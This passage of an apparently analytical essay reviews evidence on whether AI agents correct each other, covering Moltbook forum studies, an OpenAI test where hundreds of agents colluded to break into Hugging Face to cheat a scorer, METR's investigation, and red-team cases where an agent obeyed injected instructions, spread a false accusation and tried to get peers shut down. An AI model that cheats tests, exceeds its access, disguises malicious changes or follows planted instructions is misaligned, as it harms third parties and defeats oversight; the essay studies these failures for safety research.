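That may be part of the explanation, but the categories come from keywords, so an agent that resists the attack by giving philosophical reasons to keep its safety rules could land in the philosophical group. Warnings outnumbered compliant replies, which is encouraging, but an agent could follow an instruction without commenting, or promise to follow it and do nothing.

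The researchers also found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of sharing an operator, such as similar names, identical posts or matching hours of activity. One group had 141 numbered variants of the same name. A person who controls that many accounts can create the kind of false majority that models followed in the conformity experiments, so counting how many agents object or agree is of little use on such a forum.

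### Whether agents learn from votes and replies

Peer correction could also work more slowly. An agent might never reply to its critics but still write better posts afterwards. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether Moltbook's agents changed in response to each other.

To test whether votes influenced what agents posted, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to check whether the agent's next ten posts had moved closer in meaning to its popular posts or further from its unpopular ones. On average, the posts had done neither. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

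To test whether reading a post affected what an agent wrote, researchers compared the agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones. The result was nearly the same when the comparison used randomly chosen posts from the same day.

*The Moltbook Files* cites contrary work by Feng and colleagues, in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and shifted their content towards what other agents upvoted. Different measures could explain the conflict, since an agent may adopt a popular style or format without changing what it writes about.

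The tests by Li, Li and Zhou would also miss much of what matters for safety. If an agent stops recommending a dangerous program and starts warning against it, a measure of its posts' overall meaning may barely change, because the posts are still about the same program. The second test tracked the agents that wrote comments rather than those that received them, so it can't show whether criticism changed the recipients' later posts. If many of the votes were fake, agents also had good reason to ignore them.

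Agents on Moltbook hardly change, whereas models in the conformity experiments readily gave up right answers. This is probably because the models in those experiments could see their peers' answers when they answered again, while a Moltbook agent may run again hours later without any record of how others received its last post. Restarting Vaid's coding agents likewise removed most of a cheat's influence.

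An operator could give agents a longer memory by saving the criticism they receive and showing it to them before they post again. Stored lessons helped in Asad and colleagues' debates, but the researchers controlled the process that produced them. On Moltbook, anyone with an account could write the criticism. Saving all of it would also save the attacks, so the operator would need an outside check on what goes into an agent's memory.

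## Incidents in which agents could have stopped each other

Moltbook's agents rarely returned to read what others had written to them. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents did read each other's messages, and many of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents could have objected. The incident involved broken rules rather than harmful content.

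### A mistake that more than a thousand agents shared

To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the intrusion. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

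The agents were trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks and had worked out the answers in a way the test prohibited. They believed the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Most of the agents already had the right answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

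Four days of discussion did not correct this mistake. The agents had taken the belief from the same misleading published description of the test, and none could see its score while it was still running, so talking to each other gave them no new information about the scorer.

### Agents that objected

On 26 August, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. Findings published the same day by METR and OpenAI qualify this claim. Neither organization found an agent that had alerted a person, but both found agents that refused to take part or objected to a particular step.

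| What the agent did | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Judged the intrusion malicious and stayed out | The others carried on |
| Asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access | Another agent vetoed the email, and the first accepted the veto |
| Paused because the intrusion was unauthorised | Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and it resumed |
| Decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines | It kept using credentials it had no right to |

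The veto is the clearest case of successful peer correction. An agent wanted to email the owner but had doubts and asked the group, and another agent replied that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. But the vetoing agent's name, 38148C, is also the name METR gives for the agent that first opened the way into Hugging Face. That agent apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into a company.

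OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. In the message it quotes as an example, an agent only declines to take part, so it's unclear what these agents did or whether they stopped the transfer.

Neither investigation counted the refusals, but not many of the agents already in contact can have refused. Of the 533 that had been communicating for at least four hours before the intrusion began, more than 90% soon joined it. At most about 50 did not, and some of these may just have been busy with other projects.

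### Corrections that helped the group

The agents were fairly good at correcting each other when a mistake threatened their own project. They developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. They warned newcomers not to look at the prohibited answers, because they thought looking would disqualify them. When one agent tried a risky experiment and fell silent, others told everyone not to repeat it. Agents apologised for false alarms and quickly rejected a wrong prediction.

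Researchers hardly ever saw this kind of repair on Moltbook. The difference may be that these agents shared a goal and kept checking for messages that could help them reach it.

The system often failed, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that its requests to pause had been ignored. Most of the corrections protected the group's project rather than the people it might harm. As in r/fatpeoplehate, enforcing the group's norms more would not have helped the victims.

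### Why no agent alerted a person

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone outside. Another agent found a private key in a log and asked the group itself for urgent containment.

Giving agents an easy way to contact a person might have helped in these few cases, but most of the agents never considered contacting anyone. An operator could test this by adding a reporting tool to some runs and also telling the agents when to use it in half of those runs.

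People also missed opportunities to intervene. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and a security alert three days later led OpenAI to trace it to its own agents.

The checks that eventually worked did not depend on the agents. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

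### Three explanations for why so many joined

The agents that found each other may already have been inclined to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents usually discovered the group while looking for a way around a task they could not do. An agent that stopped, or that solved its task honestly, would probably never have seen the messages, so it could not have objected to them.

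This explains the agents' presence better than their behavior. Participation in the intrusion rose from about 20% of the active agents to more than 90% on the day one agent showed that a method worked. Their general willingness to cheat is unlikely to have changed so quickly, so learning from a peer that the method worked must have influenced them.

That news might have given agents a justification as well as a method. One agent recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it", though it might have continued because of the impossible task alone. METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. But agents may not state everything that influences them, and METR did not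 check the sorting in detail.

A replay could separate the effect of learning the method from the effect of seeing other agents take part, which served as a justification for joining. Researchers could restart an agent from just before it joined, keep the technical information it had received, and remove any sign that other agents were taking part. METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, but the experiment would be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran about 5% of the agents involved.

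Training may also have taught the agents to defer to each other. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes this led some to collaborate through unofficial channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. In METR's sample, 25 of the 100 agents cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour as a reason for joining. One agent, asked to risk its own task for an experiment, reasoned that it "should obey collective". It later tried to delay, but seems to have given in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

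The agents did not always defer. Some ignored requests to pause, and one dropped an experiment that might have lowered its own score. Models from developers other than OpenAI have also coordinated without authorisation. Anderson describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs, although Anthropic probably trains its models to delegate as well.

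The three explanations are compatible. Selection best explains why there were so few potential objectors, the breakthrough explains when the others joined, and deference helps explain why some agents' doubts did not last. The evidence for selection is the strongest because it comes from counts of tasks rather than a few quoted thoughts.

OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should help an agent resist a peer that tells it to go ahead, but it might also make the agent ignore a peer that tells it to stop. The agent that vetoed the email had no more authority than the one that set the six-minute deadline. One solution would be to let any peer pause a risky action but require a person's permission to resume it. But a mistaken or hostile agent could then block useful work.

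### An investigation that relied on the agents' own model

METR had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the intrusion, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The reviewing agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR then asked a second reviewing agent, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents in the group had approved the change. Those agents were themselves under investigation, so counting their approval in their favour made the review worse. METR found no evidence that either reviewer had lied.

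The counts of agents that objected or thought of alerting a person are uncertain, because METR's searches missed some cases of other behaviour that its researchers knew about and could have missed some of these agents too.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had disabled safeguards to measure what its models could do, and about 95% of the agents were an unreleased research model. In later tests, OpenAI found that its customer software and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's products behave. It is more relevant to companies' internal tests, where models may run without the usual protections.

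### Warnings and restraint in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues recorded more protective behaviour in their two-week study. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and the pressure to misbehave came from people rather than from a group of agents with a common goal.

Doug's warning to Mira about the researcher's requests was well reasoned and gave Mira new information. The pair's circular check on the supposed impostor was much weaker. They reached the right conclusion both times, but only the warning would be a good example for other agents.

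The two also helped each other download a research paper from a website that was blocking automated requests. Doug suggested other routes, and one of them worked for Mira. In the published exchange, neither agent asked whether the workaround was allowed, though it may well have been. Doug was suspicious of a stranger's request, but neither agent seems to have questioned its partner's advice.

A researcher asked another agent to post a fake system notice with hidden instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised the harm and protected its peers by refusing. Its reasoning was sound because it depended on what the message would do rather than on who claimed to have sent it.

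Ash, one of the Kimi agents, was much less reliable. A researcher persuaded it to keep its rules in a document that the researcher could edit, then added harmful instructions. It refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded each instruction until Ash complied. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed people from the chat server and, without being asked, shared the document with another agent.

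Ash also spread harmful content. After the two-week period, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner and told it that a named man was trying to hurt people. Ash emailed the invented accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook. Shapira and colleagues report that people who received the message asked about it within minutes, but do not report an objection from any other agent.

An agent recognised an impostor in one chat channel and refused to cooperate, but then obeyed the same person in a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation. Warnings from peers would be lost in the same way unless the software saved them and showed them to the agent wherever it was working.

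### What case reports can establish

A single case can prove that something is possible. The Hugging Face incident shows that even a large group of agents may not include one that alerts a person. Doug's warning shows that an agent can correct another without being assigned to do so. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail.

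Successes are especially hard to generalise from. If an agent has a chance r of resisting each attack, it will resist n independent attacks in a row with probability rⁿ. If we rule out only values of r that make the observed successes less than 5% likely, r could be as low as 5% after one success and about 81% after 14 in a row, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way.

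The agents in the 1,300 transcripts from METR's investigation were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so their decisions were probably correlated. By the formula for effective votes, a correlation of only 0.1 would make the sample equivalent to about 10 independent agents. The transcripts also all come from one incident, so they are weak evidence of how another group would behave.

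The cases that reach the public are not a random sample. Shapira and colleagues asked people to break their agents and did not record every failed attempt. Companies investigate intrusions but may never notice when one agent talks another out of a bad idea. To estimate how often agents stop each other, an operator would have to sample ordinary logs, find occasions when one agent could see another breaking a rule, whether or not anything went wrong, and have people check what the first agent did.
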